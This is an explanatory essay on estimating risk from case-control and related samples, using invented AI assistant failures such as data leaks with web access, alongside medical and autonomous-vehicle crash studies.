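Often nobody has checked even 10,000 sessions. The economist Charles Manski worked out what a case-control sample shows when the analyst knows nothing about the base rate. The individual risks could be anything between 0 and 1. If the odds ratio is above 1, the relative risk lies somewhere between 1 and the odds ratio, and the risk difference has a maximum. King and Zeng simplified Manski's formula for that maximum to

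(√OR − 1)/(√OR + 1)

For an odds ratio of 5, this is 0.382, the 38.2-point peak mentioned above. These bounds are valid but not very useful, because they always include a relative risk of 1 and a risk difference of 0. The analyst can't rule out a negligible effect on risk, however strong the association in the sample is.

King and Zeng therefore ask researchers for a range they are willing to say contains the base rate. As the base rate rises, the risk in each group always rises and the relative risk always moves towards 1, so researchers only need to calculate them at the two ends of the range. The risk difference rises to a peak and then falls, so if the peak is inside the range, they also need to calculate the risk difference there.

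They illustrate this with an invented study by Manski in which 60% of people with heart disease smoke, compared with 49% of people without it:

| What the researcher knows about the base rate | Relative risk | Risk difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 to about 1.6 | 0 to 11 |
| It is between 5% and 15% | 1.46 to 1.53 | 2.1 to 5.6 |

A rough range for the base rate nearly settles the relative risk, but the risk difference can still vary by a factor of more than two and a half. The contrast is much bigger for rare failures. If the developer knows only that between 0.01% and 1% of sessions leak data, the relative risk for web access is between 4.9 and 5.0, but the risk difference is anywhere from 0.02 to 2.2 percentage points, roughly a hundredfold range.

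King and Zeng also reanalysed a study of bacterial pneumonia in people with HIV, with 350 cases and 700 comparison patients. The original researchers reported odds ratios but also cited earlier work that put the base rate between 9.7% and 29%. For smoking, the 95% interval for the odds ratio was 1.81 to 3.64. King and Zeng's interval for the relative risk, which allows for both sampling error and the uncertain base rate, was 1.52 to 3.13. Their interval for the risk difference, which the original article did not report, was 5 to 27 percentage points.

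An alternative is to put a probability distribution on the base rate and do a standard Bayesian analysis. King and Zeng support this when researchers have good prior information. Otherwise they worry that it encourages guessing, since case-control data contain no information about the base rate and so can't correct a bad guess. A vague distribution doesn't help much either, because its average tends towards 50%, which is far too high for most AI failures.

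They would go further and have researchers stop reporting odds ratios as results, except in the unusual case where one approximates something researchers care about. Researchers would instead justify a range for the base rate and report the risks that follow from it. That seems right for a developer with access to logs, but it is harder for an outsider with a file of published incidents, who may have no defensible range to offer.

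### What the odds ratio implies about causes

None of this shows whether turning web access off would prevent leaks. Jun and Lee's causal relative risk compares how often the same kind of sessions would leak if all of them had web access with how often they would leak if none did.

They start with the usual assumption of no unmeasured confounding. Among sessions that are alike in every recorded respect, whether web access is on must have nothing to do with how likely the session was to fail anyway. Each kind of session must also occur both with and without web access. In a random sample of all sessions, that would be enough to calculate the causal relative risk. In a case-control sample it isn't, because the ordinary relative risk still depends on the base rate. (A case-population sample doesn't have this problem.)

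A ceiling on the base rate gives a range for the relative risk instead. One end is the relative risk with the base rate at its ceiling. The other is the odds ratio, which is the relative risk if failures are extremely rare. In the example where the factor is present in 70% of cases and 10% of non-cases, a ceiling of 1% puts the causal relative risk between 19.7 and 21. A ceiling of 10% puts it between about 12 and 21. With no ceiling, it could be anywhere from 1 to 21.

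No unmeasured confounding is a strong assumption for deployment data, since developers rarely record everything that makes a job risky. Jun and Lee show that two weaker assumptions also give an upper bound. The first is that the factor never prevents a failure, so any session that would leak with web access off would also leak with it on. The second is that the factor isn't concentrated in inherently safer uses, so if the developer forced web access on for everyone, or off for everyone, the sessions whose users had chosen web access would fail at least as often as the rest.

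Under these assumptions the causal relative risk is between 1 and the odds ratio, whether or not failures are rare. The first assumption gives the lower limit. The second means that confounding can only make web access look worse than it is, so the causal relative risk is no higher than the ordinary relative risk, which is no higher than the odds ratio. Jun and Lee prove that this upper limit is sharp, meaning nobody could lower it without more data or stronger assumptions.

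An upper bound like this is most useful when it is low. Jun and Lee applied their bound to students who did and didn't get into a very selective university in Pakistan, and found that attending a private school multiplied the chance of entry by less than 2. For the Brazilian gang data, their bound on the effect of being out of school was about 15, which rules out very little.

Both assumptions look reasonable for web access and data leaks if people use web access mainly for harder jobs. They would be much less reasonable for web access and factual errors, because looking something up prevents some errors.

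The second assumption often fails for safety measures. Suppose the risk factor is the absence of a safety filter, and half of all sessions come from risky products and half from safe ones. In the risky products, 2% of sessions fail without the filter and 0.5% fail with it. In the safe products, the figures are 0.04% and 0.01%. The developer sensibly has the filter on in 90% of the risky sessions and only 10% of the safe ones. Overall, 0.24% of sessions without the filter fail and 0.45% of those with it do, so the odds ratio is about 0.52. Yet removing the filter quadruples the risk in both kinds of product, so the odds ratio is not an upper bound here. Comparing sessions within each kind of product would fix the problem.

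Under either set of assumptions, a tight upper limit on the causal risk difference requires a ceiling on the base rate. In the 70% and 10% example, the difference could be as large as 64 percentage points without a ceiling, but is at most 6.3 points if the base rate is no higher than 1%.

### Whether the factor was necessary for a failure

After an incident, people usually ask about that failure and not about the average session. If a customer's data leaked while web access was on, would it have leaked with web access off? *Retrospective Causal Attribution under Case-Control Sampling*, from September 2026, studies the probability of necessity. Among sessions that had the factor and failed, it is the share that would not have failed without the factor. (The attributable fraction covers all failures, including those without the factor.)

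If there is no confounding and web access never prevents a leak, the probability of necessity is

(p₁ − p₀)/p₁ = 1 − 1/RR

In the invented deployment it is 80%. Of the 1,000 failed sessions with web access on, about 200 would have leaked data anyway.

The formula contains the relative risk, so the exact answer requires the base rate. The paper also derives a version for rare failures that doesn't. With a single factor and nothing to adjust for, this amounts to replacing the relative risk with the odds ratio:

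exact probability of necessity = (1 − p₀) × (1 − 1/OR)

rare-failure version = 1 − 1/OR

For web access, the rare-failure version gives 80.1%, which is close enough for practical purposes. If half of all sessions failed without the factor, the rare-failure version would still give 80% for an odds ratio of 5, but the right answer would be 40%. Under the same assumptions, the rare-failure version either overstates how often the factor was necessary or gets it right.

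The paper applies both versions to 4,266 young children with moderate-to-severe diarrhoea and 6,000 comparison children in four African countries. It uses an estimated base rate of 8%, based on published studies and expert opinion. For children infected with the parasite Cryptosporidium, the version with the base rate gave an estimate that 40.9% of the cases would not have occurred without the infection, while the version without it gave 46.2%. For rotavirus, the figures were 73.9% and 82.1%. Studying more children would narrow the confidence intervals but would not close these gaps.

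If web access prevents some leaks while causing others, the exact formula gives only a lower bound. With risks of 0.5% and 0.1%, every session that leaks with web access off might have been safe with it on. In that case, web access was necessary for all the leaks that occurred with it on, and the true figure is 100% instead of 80%. We can't tell from the base rate which figure is right, because nobody sees the same session both with and without web access.

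## When risk factors can be ranked without a base rate

A developer deciding what to fix first may only need to know which risk factor matters most, and it can often learn this from a valid case-control sample without knowing how often its assistant fails. But the relative risk, the risk difference and the attributable fraction can each rank the same factors differently, so the developer has to decide which ranking it needs.

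### One rare failure

When a single kind of failure is rare both with and without each factor, the odds ratio is again close to the relative risk (RR), and the non-failures give a good estimate of the factor frequency, f. Only the base rate, b, is missing.

As a weighted average of the two risks, the base rate is

b = f × p₁ + (1 − f) × p₀ = p₀ × [1 + f(RR − 1)]

Solving for p₀ and multiplying by RR − 1 gives

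risk difference = b × (RR − 1) / [1 + f(RR − 1)]

Everything after b in the formula comes from the sample. For web access, that part is 4/1.8, so the risk difference is about 2.2 times the base rate. If the developer's guess at b is ten times too high, every factor's risk difference is also ten times too high, and the order stays the same. Jun and Lee derive a formula of the same form for case-population samples, where it is exact even when failures are common.

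The attributable fraction doesn't need b at all. Let q be the share of failures in which the factor was present. If the effect is causal, removing the factor cuts the number of those failures by a share 1 − 1/RR and leaves the other failures alone, so

attributable fraction = q × (1 − 1/RR)

For web access this is 0.556 × 0.8, or 44%. The full table of a million sessions gives the same figure. With web access off everywhere, 0.1% of sessions would fail, so there would be 1,000 failures instead of 1,800.

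Here are four more invented factors. The risk differences assume a base rate of 0.18%.

| Factor | Share of sessions | Relative risk | Extra failures per 10,000 sessions with the factor | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a password manager | 0.1% | 20 | 336 | 1.9% |
| Memory of earlier sessions | 90% | 3 | 13 | 64% |
| Email access | 5% | 2.5 | 25 | 7% |
| Long conversation | 50% | 2 | 12 | 33% |

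Having the password manager on raises the risk of failure far more than any other feature, but removing it would prevent fewer than one in fifty failures. Long conversations only double the risk, yet they account for a third of failures. Memory has a higher relative risk than email access but a smaller risk difference, because memory is on in most sessions and causes many of the failures, so the risk without it is only about a third of the base rate. Tripling that risk adds less than multiplying the higher risk without email access by 2.5.

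The attributable fraction is the right measure for choosing one fix to apply across the whole deployment, if the fixes cost about the same and work completely. The risk difference is better for deciding which feature to turn off in a given session, because it measures the failures avoided each time. But the sample gives only the order of the features, so it can't show whether even the top one causes enough failures to be worth turning off.

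The relative risk is most useful for finding causes, and it may also carry over better to another deployment. In *Fundamental Measures of Disease Occurrence and Association*, Breslow and Day compare breast cancer rates in two generations of Icelandic women. The ratio of the rates stayed between 1.66 and 1.81 from women's forties to their eighties, while the difference rose from 27 to 91 cases per 100,000 a year. An attributable fraction carries over less well because it changes with how often people use a feature.

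The choice of measure can greatly change how risk factors rank. Ferguson, O'Leary and colleagues (2019), in *Graphical comparisons of relative disease burden across multiple risk factors*, ranked ten risk factors for stroke using a large set of case-control data from many countries. Heart conditions had the highest odds ratio, 3.18, but accounted for only 9.1% of strokes because just 4.9% of the comparison group had them. High blood pressure had an odds ratio of 2.98 and accounted for 47.9%. Lack of physical activity had an odds ratio of only 1.65 but accounted for 35.5%, the second-largest share. The 99% intervals put high blood pressure clearly first by share of strokes, but leave the order of second and third place uncertain.

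Ferguson and colleagues also give a shortcut, which multiplies the factor's share of the comparison group by the natural logarithm of the odds ratio. It ranks all ten stroke factors correctly but works badly for strong, rare factors. For the password manager, it gives 0.3% instead of 1.9%.

The formula with q has an advantage when the developer has matched the comparison sessions to the failures, say by customer. Matching can distort the factor's share of the comparison group, but q comes from the failures alone. *Public Health Impact of Extremely Low-Frequency Electromagnetic Fields* notes that the formula stays valid with matching and with adjusted odds ratios. The risk difference still needs f, so a matched sample may support a ranking by attributable fraction but not by risk difference.

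Very small samples need a correction. Suppose a factor is present in 60% of failures and 40% of non-failures, and the developer has ten of each. The true attributable fraction is 33%, but according to Rubin (2018), in *A Small Sample Correction for Estimating Attributable Risk in Case-Control Studies*, the usual estimate is about 6 percentage points too low on average. Adding one to the number of non-failures without the factor, where the formula divides by that number, removes almost all of this bias. The estimate is still very noisy, so a ranking from twenty records wouldn't mean much.

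Attributable fractions also can't be added together. The four in the table sum to 106%, because some failures need two factors at once and are counted under both, since removing either would prevent them. In an invented example from Breslow and Day, smoking accounts for over 70% of lung cancers among a group of factory workers and asbestos for about 60%, but removing both would prevent 89%. After fixing the top factor, a developer should therefore recalculate how many failures each remaining fix would prevent.

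### When failures are common

If failures are common, odds ratios can rank risk factors in the wrong order, even for a single kind of failure. Suppose an assistant is given a multi-step task in 90% of sessions with wrong answers and 60% of other sessions, an odds ratio of 6. The user has uploaded a scanned document in 7% of sessions with wrong answers and 1% of other sessions, an odds ratio of about 7.5. Scanned documents have the higher relative risk when wrong answers are very rare, but multi-step tasks do once more than about 5.5% of sessions fail. At a base rate of 30%, the relative risk is 4.0 for multi-step tasks and 2.6 for scanned documents.

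The developer doesn't need the exact base rate to rank the risk factors. If it is confident that fewer than 5% of sessions fail, scanned documents rank first. A case-population sample would avoid the problem because it gives relative risks directly.

Comparisons between deployments are less reliable, because the risk without the factor may differ greatly between them. If 40% of uses fail without the factor, an odds ratio of 6 is a relative risk of 2.0. If 1% fail without it, an odds ratio of 3 is a relative risk of 2.9. Ranking the two by odds ratio therefore gives the wrong order for relative risk, but the right order for risk difference, which is 40 percentage points in the first case and 1.9 in the second.

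Ignoring the base rate often makes little difference to the ranking of risk factors, even when failures are moderately common. *Retrospective Causal Attribution under Case-Control Sampling* proves that when estimating how often a factor was necessary for a failure, the error from ignoring the base rate shrinks in proportion to the base rate. In its simulations, the error was 8.5% of the correct value at a base rate of 10%. In the study of childhood diarrhoea described earlier, rotavirus ranks well ahead of Cryptosporidium with or without the base rate. Of the 4,266 cases, 752 had rotavirus and 498 had Cryptosporidium. Multiplying these shares by the paper's estimates of necessity gives attributable fractions of 13.0% and 4.8% with the base rate, and 14.5% and 5.4% without it.

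### Comparing different failures

The base rate cancels out of a ranking only if all the risk factors are for the same failure. Suppose one feature has an odds ratio of 10 for a failure that otherwise happens once in a million uses, and another has an odds ratio of 2 for a failure that otherwise happens once in a thousand. Ranking by odds ratio would put the first feature higher, even though it adds only 9 failures per million uses and the second adds about 1,000.

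Smoking is the standard medical example. Breslow and Day note that its relative risk is at least five times as high for lung cancer as for coronary heart disease, but the difference in death rates between smokers and nonsmokers is generally larger for heart disease, which is much more common. Some researchers concluded that only differences should count. Breslow and Day prefer to analyze relative risks and convert the result to a difference at the end. That conversion requires the disease rate among people without the risk factor.

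To rank fixes by the total number of failures they would prevent, a developer needs only to know how many failures of each kind there are. *Mortality attributable to tobacco* describes how researchers estimated smoking deaths in China and South Africa by multiplying total deaths by the attributable fraction. With a complete record of 1,800 data leaks, the developer could use the same method to work out that web access accounts for 800 of them, without knowing how many sessions there were. If the developer also has a complete record of 200 wrongly deleted documents, and permission to edit files accounts for 90% of those, then removing that permission would prevent 180 failures, while turning off web access would prevent 800. Incomplete records would still give the right order if they left out the same share of each kind of failure.

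But a deleted document may be worse than a leak, and if it is more than about 4.4 times as bad, removing the permission does more good. In the one-in-a-million example, the rare failure would have to be more than about 110 times as bad as the common one for the first feature to matter more.

Published severity ratings rarely support this kind of calculation. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to rate risks from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), but a 4 on that scale isn't necessarily twice as bad as a 2. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for assessing AI risks from incident records, needs only a severity ranking, which it combines with how often each group of people is harmed in the recorded incidents. A ranking is enough to compare two features if one adds more failures than the other at or above every level of severity. Otherwise someone has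 to decide how many minor failures are as bad as one serious failure, which can't be estimated from a sample.

### Factors that occur together

A harmless feature can rank highly because people tend to use it alongside a dangerous one. Suppose a calendar plug-in has no effect on leaks, but web access is on in 80% of non-failures with the plug-in and 10% of those without it. Breslow and Day (1980), in *General Considerations for the Analysis of Case-Control Studies*, give a formula for the distortion. With c₁ and c₀ for those two shares, and 5 as the odds ratio for web access, it is

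[1 + c₁(5 − 1)] / [1 + c₀(5 − 1)] = 4.2/1.4 = 3

The plug-in appears to triple the odds of a leak, which ranks it above email access in the earlier table, but its odds ratio would be 1 if we compared only sessions with the same web access setting.

This distortion has a limit. For another factor to fully account for a relative risk of 9, it must multiply the risk at least ninefold and be at least nine times as common when the first factor is present. So a harmless feature shouldn't have the highest relative risk on a list if the one feature responsible for its apparent effect is also on the list. But several confounders together can distort the result more than one can. Breslow and Day calculate that two independent confounders that each inflate an odds ratio by a factor of 1.93 would together inflate it by a factor of 3.72.

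Putting every factor into one logistic regression and ranking the results can also be misleading. Suppose web access causes leaks only by bringing untrusted text into the conversation. If the regression also includes "untrusted text present", the odds ratio for web access will be about 1, even though turning off web access would prevent leaks. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* calls this the "Table 2 fallacy", a term that Westreich and Greenland popularised in 2013 for reading every coefficient in one model as a comparable effect. *Reflection on modern methods* notes that estimating the effect of a different factor generally requires a different model.

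The stroke ranking has this weakness. Ferguson and colleagues adjusted each factor for the other nine, so any strokes that inactivity causes by raising blood pressure don't count towards inactivity. Inactivity may therefore rank higher than its 35.5% suggests. For each feature, an AI developer should adjust for the other features that cause its use, but not for those that result from it.

### Adjusted and unadjusted odds ratios

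Even without confounding, adjusting for another factor can change an odds ratio. Statisticians call this non-collapsibility. Take the earlier assistant whose sessions were half easy jobs and half hard ones, and suppose web access is equally common in both:

| Jobs | Risk with web access off | Risk with web access on | Odds ratio | Relative risk | Risk difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
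| Easy | 5% | 20.8% | 5.0 | 4.2 | 15.8 |
| Hard | 60% | 88.2% | 5.0 | 1.5 | 28.2 |
| All | 32.5% | 54.5% | 2.5 | 1.7 | 22.0 |

The odds ratio is 5 for easy jobs and 5 for hard jobs, but 2.5 for all jobs together, and both figures are correct. The overall relative risk and risk difference lie between the values for the two groups. *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework* (Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki, 2016) shows that the overall causal relative risk and risk difference are always weighted averages of the group values, and gives the weights. It also shows that no such general weights exist for the odds ratio.

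This happens because odds divide by the number of non-failures, which the factor changes. Web access is equally common in easy and hard jobs, but it makes many hard jobs fail that would otherwise have succeeded. Among the non-failures, hard jobs make up 30% of sessions with web access off and only 13% of those with it on. This makes job difficulty look like a confounder in the comparison group, although it isn't one in the deployment as a whole.

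A developer could easily get a ranking wrong by comparing an adjusted odds ratio with an unadjusted one. Suppose one team reports an odds ratio of 5 for web access after adjusting for difficulty, and another reports an unadjusted odds ratio of 3 for a different feature that, like web access, is equally common in easy and hard jobs. The second feature adds more failures per session, because the unadjusted odds ratio for web access is only 2.5, but ranking by the reported figures would put web access first.

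Non-collapsibility can't make a harmful factor look protective. *Rothman diagrams* (2023) shows geometrically that it moves the overall odds ratio towards 1 but never past it. The effect is also usually small. Pearce (2026), in *Collapsibility in case-control studies*, gives an example in which 22.5% of people get a disease and the relative risk is 2 for men, for women and overall. The odds ratio is 2.43 before adjusting for sex and 2.50 after. This gap nearly disappears when failures are rare in the population, even if they make up half of a case-control sample. Pearce also shows that the gap doesn't arise in a case-population sample.

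When failures are common, the gap makes it harder to check for confounding. Researchers often treat a change of more than 10% in the odds ratio after adjustment as a sign of confounding. *Noncollapsibility and its role in quantifying confounding bias in logistic regression* (Schuster, Twisk and colleagues, 2021) simulated 1,372 combinations of effects and sample sizes and found that this rule can overstate or understate confounding. The paper recommends comparing the unadjusted odds ratio with one from data weighted so that the groups with and without the factor are alike in other respects. Both odds ratios then describe the whole population, so any difference between them is due to confounding.

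*Making apples from oranges* (Daniel, Zhang and Farewell, 2020) describes a way to convert odds ratios within groups into overall ones, so that researchers can compare results that adjust for different things. For web access, the developer would predict each session's risk with access on and with it off, average each set of predictions, and calculate one odds ratio from the two averages. With a case-control sample of common failures, the developer needs the base rate to make those predictions.

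## Lists of failures with no comparison group

Suppose the developer has records of only the 1,800 leaks, 1,000 of them with web access on. This sample has the cases of a case-control study but no controls. Prentice and Pyke's result for logistic regression requires records of both outcomes. If every record is a failure, the fitted intercept tends to infinity, and any slope then fits the data equally well.

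So even the odds ratio is out of reach. Let q again be the share of failures in which the factor was present, and f the share of all sessions in which it was. Bayes' rule gives

q/(1 − q) = RR × f/(1 − f)

The left side comes from the file and equals 1,000/800 = 1.25. The right side has two unknowns, so the relative risk depends entirely on what the developer assumes about f:

| Share of all sessions with web access on | Relative risk |
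|---|---|
| 10% | 11.3 |
| 20% | 5 |
| 55.6% | 1 |
| 80% | 0.31 |

"Most of our leaks involved web access" is true in every row, including the one where sessions with web access are 69% less likely to leak. Collecting ten times as many leaks would make the 55.6% estimate more precise but wouldn't rule out any of these rows.

A rough estimate of f can still show whether failure is more likely with web access on. If the developer is sure that web access is on in 10% to 30% of sessions, the relative risk is between 2.9 and 11.3. It would be 1 or less only if web access were on in at least 55.6% of sessions.

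Combinations of factors are just as hard to interpret. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) searched 2,703 US crash records from partly and highly automated cars for features that occur together. But rain and wet roads also occur together in driving without crashes, so a pair that stands out in crash records may be dangerous or just common. Among failures, the odds ratio linking two factors equals their odds ratio across all use, multiplied by the ratio of their joint relative risk to the product of their separate relative risks.

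### What the file can still show

One verified record proves that a failure can happen. The number of distinct verified records is the minimum number of failures. If the total number of sessions is also known, the records give a minimum base rate. For example, 1,800 sessions with verified leaks out of a million means that at least 0.18% of sessions leaked.

Counts can rise without the risk rising, though. If recorded leaks double while use triples, the number of recorded leaks per use falls by a third. Mengesha and colleagues note that monthly counts in the OECD's monitor reflect growth in deployment and media attention as well as how often each use causes harm.

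The file also sets an upper limit on the attributable fraction. Of the 1,800 recorded leaks, 800 happened in sessions without web access, so removing web access could prevent at most the other 1,000, or 55.6%. (The true figure in the invented deployment is 44%.) A developer looking for one big fix can therefore rule out any feature that appears in only a few failures, even without a comparison group.

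Detailed records can show how failures happen. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes work that used language models to infer possible causes from incident reports. This was part of fault-tree analysis, which works backwards from a failure to the events that could have produced it. Other researchers have studied which categories of harm recur and where real harms differ from the risks developers expected.

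A list also shows how common each factor is among recorded cases. According to *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025), records in the AI Incident Database cover the organisations involved, what the system does, who was affected and the type of harm. These proportions do not measure risk, since, as Chen, Chhun and colleagues point out in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), estimating risk also requires data on how widely people use the systems and how often they report incidents.

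### How the comparison group sets the measure

Once the developer has a comparison group, the calculation is simple. It divides the odds that web access was on among the failures, 1.25, by the odds that it was on in the comparison group. Labrecque, Hunink and colleagues (2020), in *Do Case-Control Studies Always Estimate Odds Ratios?*, show that the choice of group determines what the result estimates:

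| Comparison group | Measure | If 0.18% of sessions fail | If 18% of sessions fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-failures | Odds ratio | 5.02 | 9.0 |
| All sessions | Relative risk | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Hours of use | Rate ratio | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The 0.18% column shows the invented deployment. The 18% column shows a much worse assistant, which fails in 50% of sessions with web access and 10% of those without. In both columns, web access is on in 55.6% of failures. For the last row, suppose that sessions with web access last twice as long as the others and so make up a third of all hours. The failure rate with web access is then five times as high per session but only 2.5 times as high per hour.

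Medical researchers tend to call all three results odds ratios. Labrecque and colleagues checked 20 highly cited case-control studies and found that 19 reported an odds ratio, but only 4 had a design that estimates one. Another 13 had designs that estimate a rate ratio.

Production logs can supply the non-failures, but someone has to confirm that each sampled session really didn't fail.

### All use as the comparison

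A random sample of all sessions makes that checking unnecessary, and it gives the relative risk even when failures are common. Imbens and Lancaster worked out how to analyse such data in *Case-Control Studies with Contaminated Controls* (1993; journal version, Lancaster and Imbens 1996). The controls are "contaminated" because a sample of all sessions includes failures. Jun and Lee find the name ironic, because the contamination makes the relative risk easier to estimate.

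The developer may not need a sample if its usage statistics already count the sessions with web access on. It then knows f exactly, and its estimate of the relative risk is practically as precise as if someone had checked all million sessions for leaks.

The main assumption is that the failures and the comparison sample come from the same body of use. If the leaks date from March to June and the comparison sessions only from late June, after web access became the default, f will be too high and the relative risk too low.

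With several factors, the developer can pool the two samples and fit a logistic regression that predicts which sample each record came from. The odds that a record came from the failure file are proportional to the risk of failure, not to the odds of failure. The slopes are therefore logs of relative risks, and the model is right only if each factor multiplies the risk. Imbens and Lancaster warn that an ordinary logistic fit to the pooled records is wrong if the failures themselves follow a logistic model. The error is small when failures are rare, and for common failures they provide an estimator that works without a known base rate.

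If the developer does know the base rate b, the risk with web access on is b × q/f, or 0.18% × 0.556/0.2 = 0.5%. When failures are common, sampling error can push this estimate above 100%. Imbens and Lancaster studied an earlier estimator with the same weakness. They calculated that if 90% of the population had the outcome and the factor had no effect, the estimator would fail to give a finite answer about 36% of the time with 50 records in each sample.

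Outsiders can sometimes use this design too. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to reports of harm from one system, such as an algorithm that decides on loans. It compares each group's share of the reports with its known share of all applicants. Dividing the first share by the second gives the group's risk relative to the average for everyone, which for web access would be 55.6/20 = 2.8 instead of 5.

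Dai and colleagues also show how to account for a group that reports harm more readily than others. If a group files at most 1.25 times as many reports per harm as the average, and makes up at least 1.75 times its expected share of reports, its risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average. They tested the method on vaccine side effects and mortgage decisions, and it identified groups already known to suffer more harm. They exclude catalogues of one-off accidents because the method needs individual reports about one system. The AI Incident Database covers many systems, so it has no single population of users to compare with.

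Public data on self-driving cars allow a similar comparison, with miles in place of sessions. US regulators publish crash reports that include the city. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) combines these with figures from the robotaxi company Waymo. Of the driverless miles Waymo had driven in four cities, 31.4% were in San Francisco. If San Francisco also had 45% of Waymo's crashes in those cities (an invented figure), its crash rate per mile would be (0.45/0.55)/(0.314/0.686) ≈ 1.8 times the rate in the other three combined.

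### Failures of another kind

Often the only other records available are also records of failures. Drug regulators have this problem, because people don't file reports when they take a drug and feel fine. One solution is the reporting odds ratio, which *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (2026) defines as the odds that a report of one side effect involves the drug, divided by the same odds for reports of other side effects.

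An AI developer could compare leaks with, say, arithmetic mistakes:

| | Web access on | Web access off |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks | 1,000 | 800 |
| Arithmetic mistakes | 500 | 2,000 |

The reporting odds ratio is (1,000/800)/(500/2,000) = 5. Both kinds of failure come from the same deployment, so the unknown f cancels:

reporting odds ratio = RR for leaks / RR for arithmetic mistakes

This ratio equals the relative risk for leaks only if web access has no effect on arithmetic mistakes. If web access also made arithmetic mistakes ten times as likely, the ratio would be 0.5, and web access would seem to reduce the risk of leaks.

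An alternative, the proportional reporting ratio, compares shares instead of odds. Leaks make up 67% of the failures with web access on and 29% of those with it off, a ratio of 2.3. If the file had ten times as many arithmetic mistakes, the proportional reporting ratio would be 4.3, while the reporting odds ratio would still be 5. *The reporting odds ratio and its advantages over the proportional reporting ratio* (2004) argues that the reporting odds ratio can estimate a relative risk if analysts choose the comparison reports as they would choose a comparison group in a case-control study, but that the proportional reporting ratio doesn't estimate one.

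Some drug-safety researchers interpret this ratio more cautiously. *Drug spectrum and disproportionality signals for diabetes insipidus in FAERS*, an analysis of side-effect reports to the US drug regulator, flags a drug only if it has at least three relevant reports and the lower end of the ratio's 95% interval is above 1. Even then, it treats the ratio as a sign of disproportionate reporting, not as a measure of risk.

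Nobody seems to have published a reporting odds ratio for AI incidents yet. The AI Incident Database has the fields needed to calculate one. An analyst could compare the ratio of privacy harms to other harms for chatbots with the same ratio for image generators, without knowing how many people use either. But the analyst would need a comparison harm that both products cause equally often per use, and that would be hard to find. A developer's own bug reports look more promising, because some bugs plausibly have nothing to do with the feature being studied.

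### Crashes compared with other crashes

The comparison group can also be the same kind of failure in a different system. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) uses 548 crashes of self-driving cars in California as cases and matches each with five crashes of human-driven cars by location, road type, day of the week and time of day. Neither group includes driving without a crash.

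The odds ratio for dawn or dusk was 5.25, which Abdel-Aty and Ding read as a higher chance of a crash for self-driving cars than for human drivers in those conditions. It doesn't show that. If both kinds of car do the same share of their driving at dawn or dusk, the ratio is

RR of dawn or dusk for self-driving cars / RR of dawn or dusk for human drivers

Suppose self-driving cars crash once per million miles in daylight and 5.25 times at dusk, while human drivers crash 10 times per million miles in both. The odds ratio for dusk is 5.25, but self-driving cars still crash just over half as often as human drivers at dusk. Abdel-Aty and Ding say direct comparisons aren't viable because the two kinds of car differ so much in exposure, yet they conclude that self-driving cars are generally safer in most scenarios.

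The odds ratio of 5.25 also looks fragile. In their supplement, Abdel-Aty and Ding report that only 14 of the self-driving crashes (2.55%) happened at dawn or dusk, compared with 4.89% of all the human-driven crashes they collected. Without matching or adjustment, those figures give an odds ratio of about 0.5. Matching can reverse a comparison for good reasons, but they matched on time of day, which largely determines whether it is dawn or dusk. That leaves little variation for estimating the effect.

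Jang (2026) makes a more limited claim from similar data in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*. Jang compares the mix of crash types in driverless cars with the mix in police-reported human crashes, and states that this can't show which group crashes more. The share of crashes in which one car turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on which crashes counted as reportable and how Jang weighted the human data.

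An outside estimate of the overall crash rate would turn those shares into rates. Jang cites a study that found Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers. If that figure applied to the crashes in Jang's data, the driverless cars would have 0.07 to 0.15 times the human rate of turn-across-path crashes.

### The same user at another time

In 1991 the epidemiologist Malcolm Maclure introduced the case-crossover design, which compares each person just before an event with the same person at other times. Researchers have used it to study whether anger triggers heart attacks and whether phone calls while driving cause collisions.

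Suppose 300 users each had one leak. For each user, the developer picks an earlier session at random, without checking whether it leaked. Web access was on in only the leaking session for 100 users, and in only the earlier session for 20. It was the same in both sessions for the other 180, so they don't affect the estimate. The estimated relative risk is 100/20 = 5.

Anything constant about a user, such as their profession, can't distort this comparison, but the difficulty of that day's job still can. Maclure and Mittleman (2000) report that the design works best when the factor comes and goes, its effect is immediate and brief, and the event is abrupt. The design suits a study of leaks and web access if users turn web access on for only some sessions. It works poorly for a memory feature that most users leave on permanently, especially if the feature causes trouble only after weeks of stored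 data.

The design also assumes that the factor was as common at the earlier time as at the later one. Suppose web access has no effect on leaks, but each user has it on in 10% of sessions in the earlier period and 20% in the later one. The expected ratio is (0.2 × 0.9)/(0.1 × 0.8) = 2.25, so web access appears to raise the risk of leaks only because it became more common.

The data would have to come from production logs that link sessions by account, because published incident reports rarely describe the user's earlier sessions. For an agent that runs for hours, one log may be enough, because the developer could compare the tools the agent used in the five minutes before it deleted a file with those it used in another five minutes earlier in the same run.

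### Blameless drivers as a sample of traffic

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo note that the federal crash reports on automated cars lack exposure measures such as miles travelled. Traffic researchers have long had the same problem with ordinary crash files. According to *Quasi-induced exposure revisited*, they developed a workaround in the late 1960s that uses the innocent parties in crashes as a sample of everyone on the road.

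GAO, the US Congress's audit office, used the method on a database of 340,000 records. It assumed that the not-at-fault drivers in two-vehicle crashes were a random sample of the drivers and vehicles on the road. The usual measure is a group's share of at-fault drivers divided by its share of not-at-fault drivers. *The difference in quasi-induced exposure to crashes involving various hazardous driving actions* calls this the relative crash involvement ratio. If young drivers are 30% of at-fault drivers and 15% of not-at-fault drivers, the ratio is 2. The odds ratio, (0.3/0.7)/(0.15/0.85) ≈ 2.4, estimates how many times as often young drivers cause crashes as other drivers do, for the same amount of driving.

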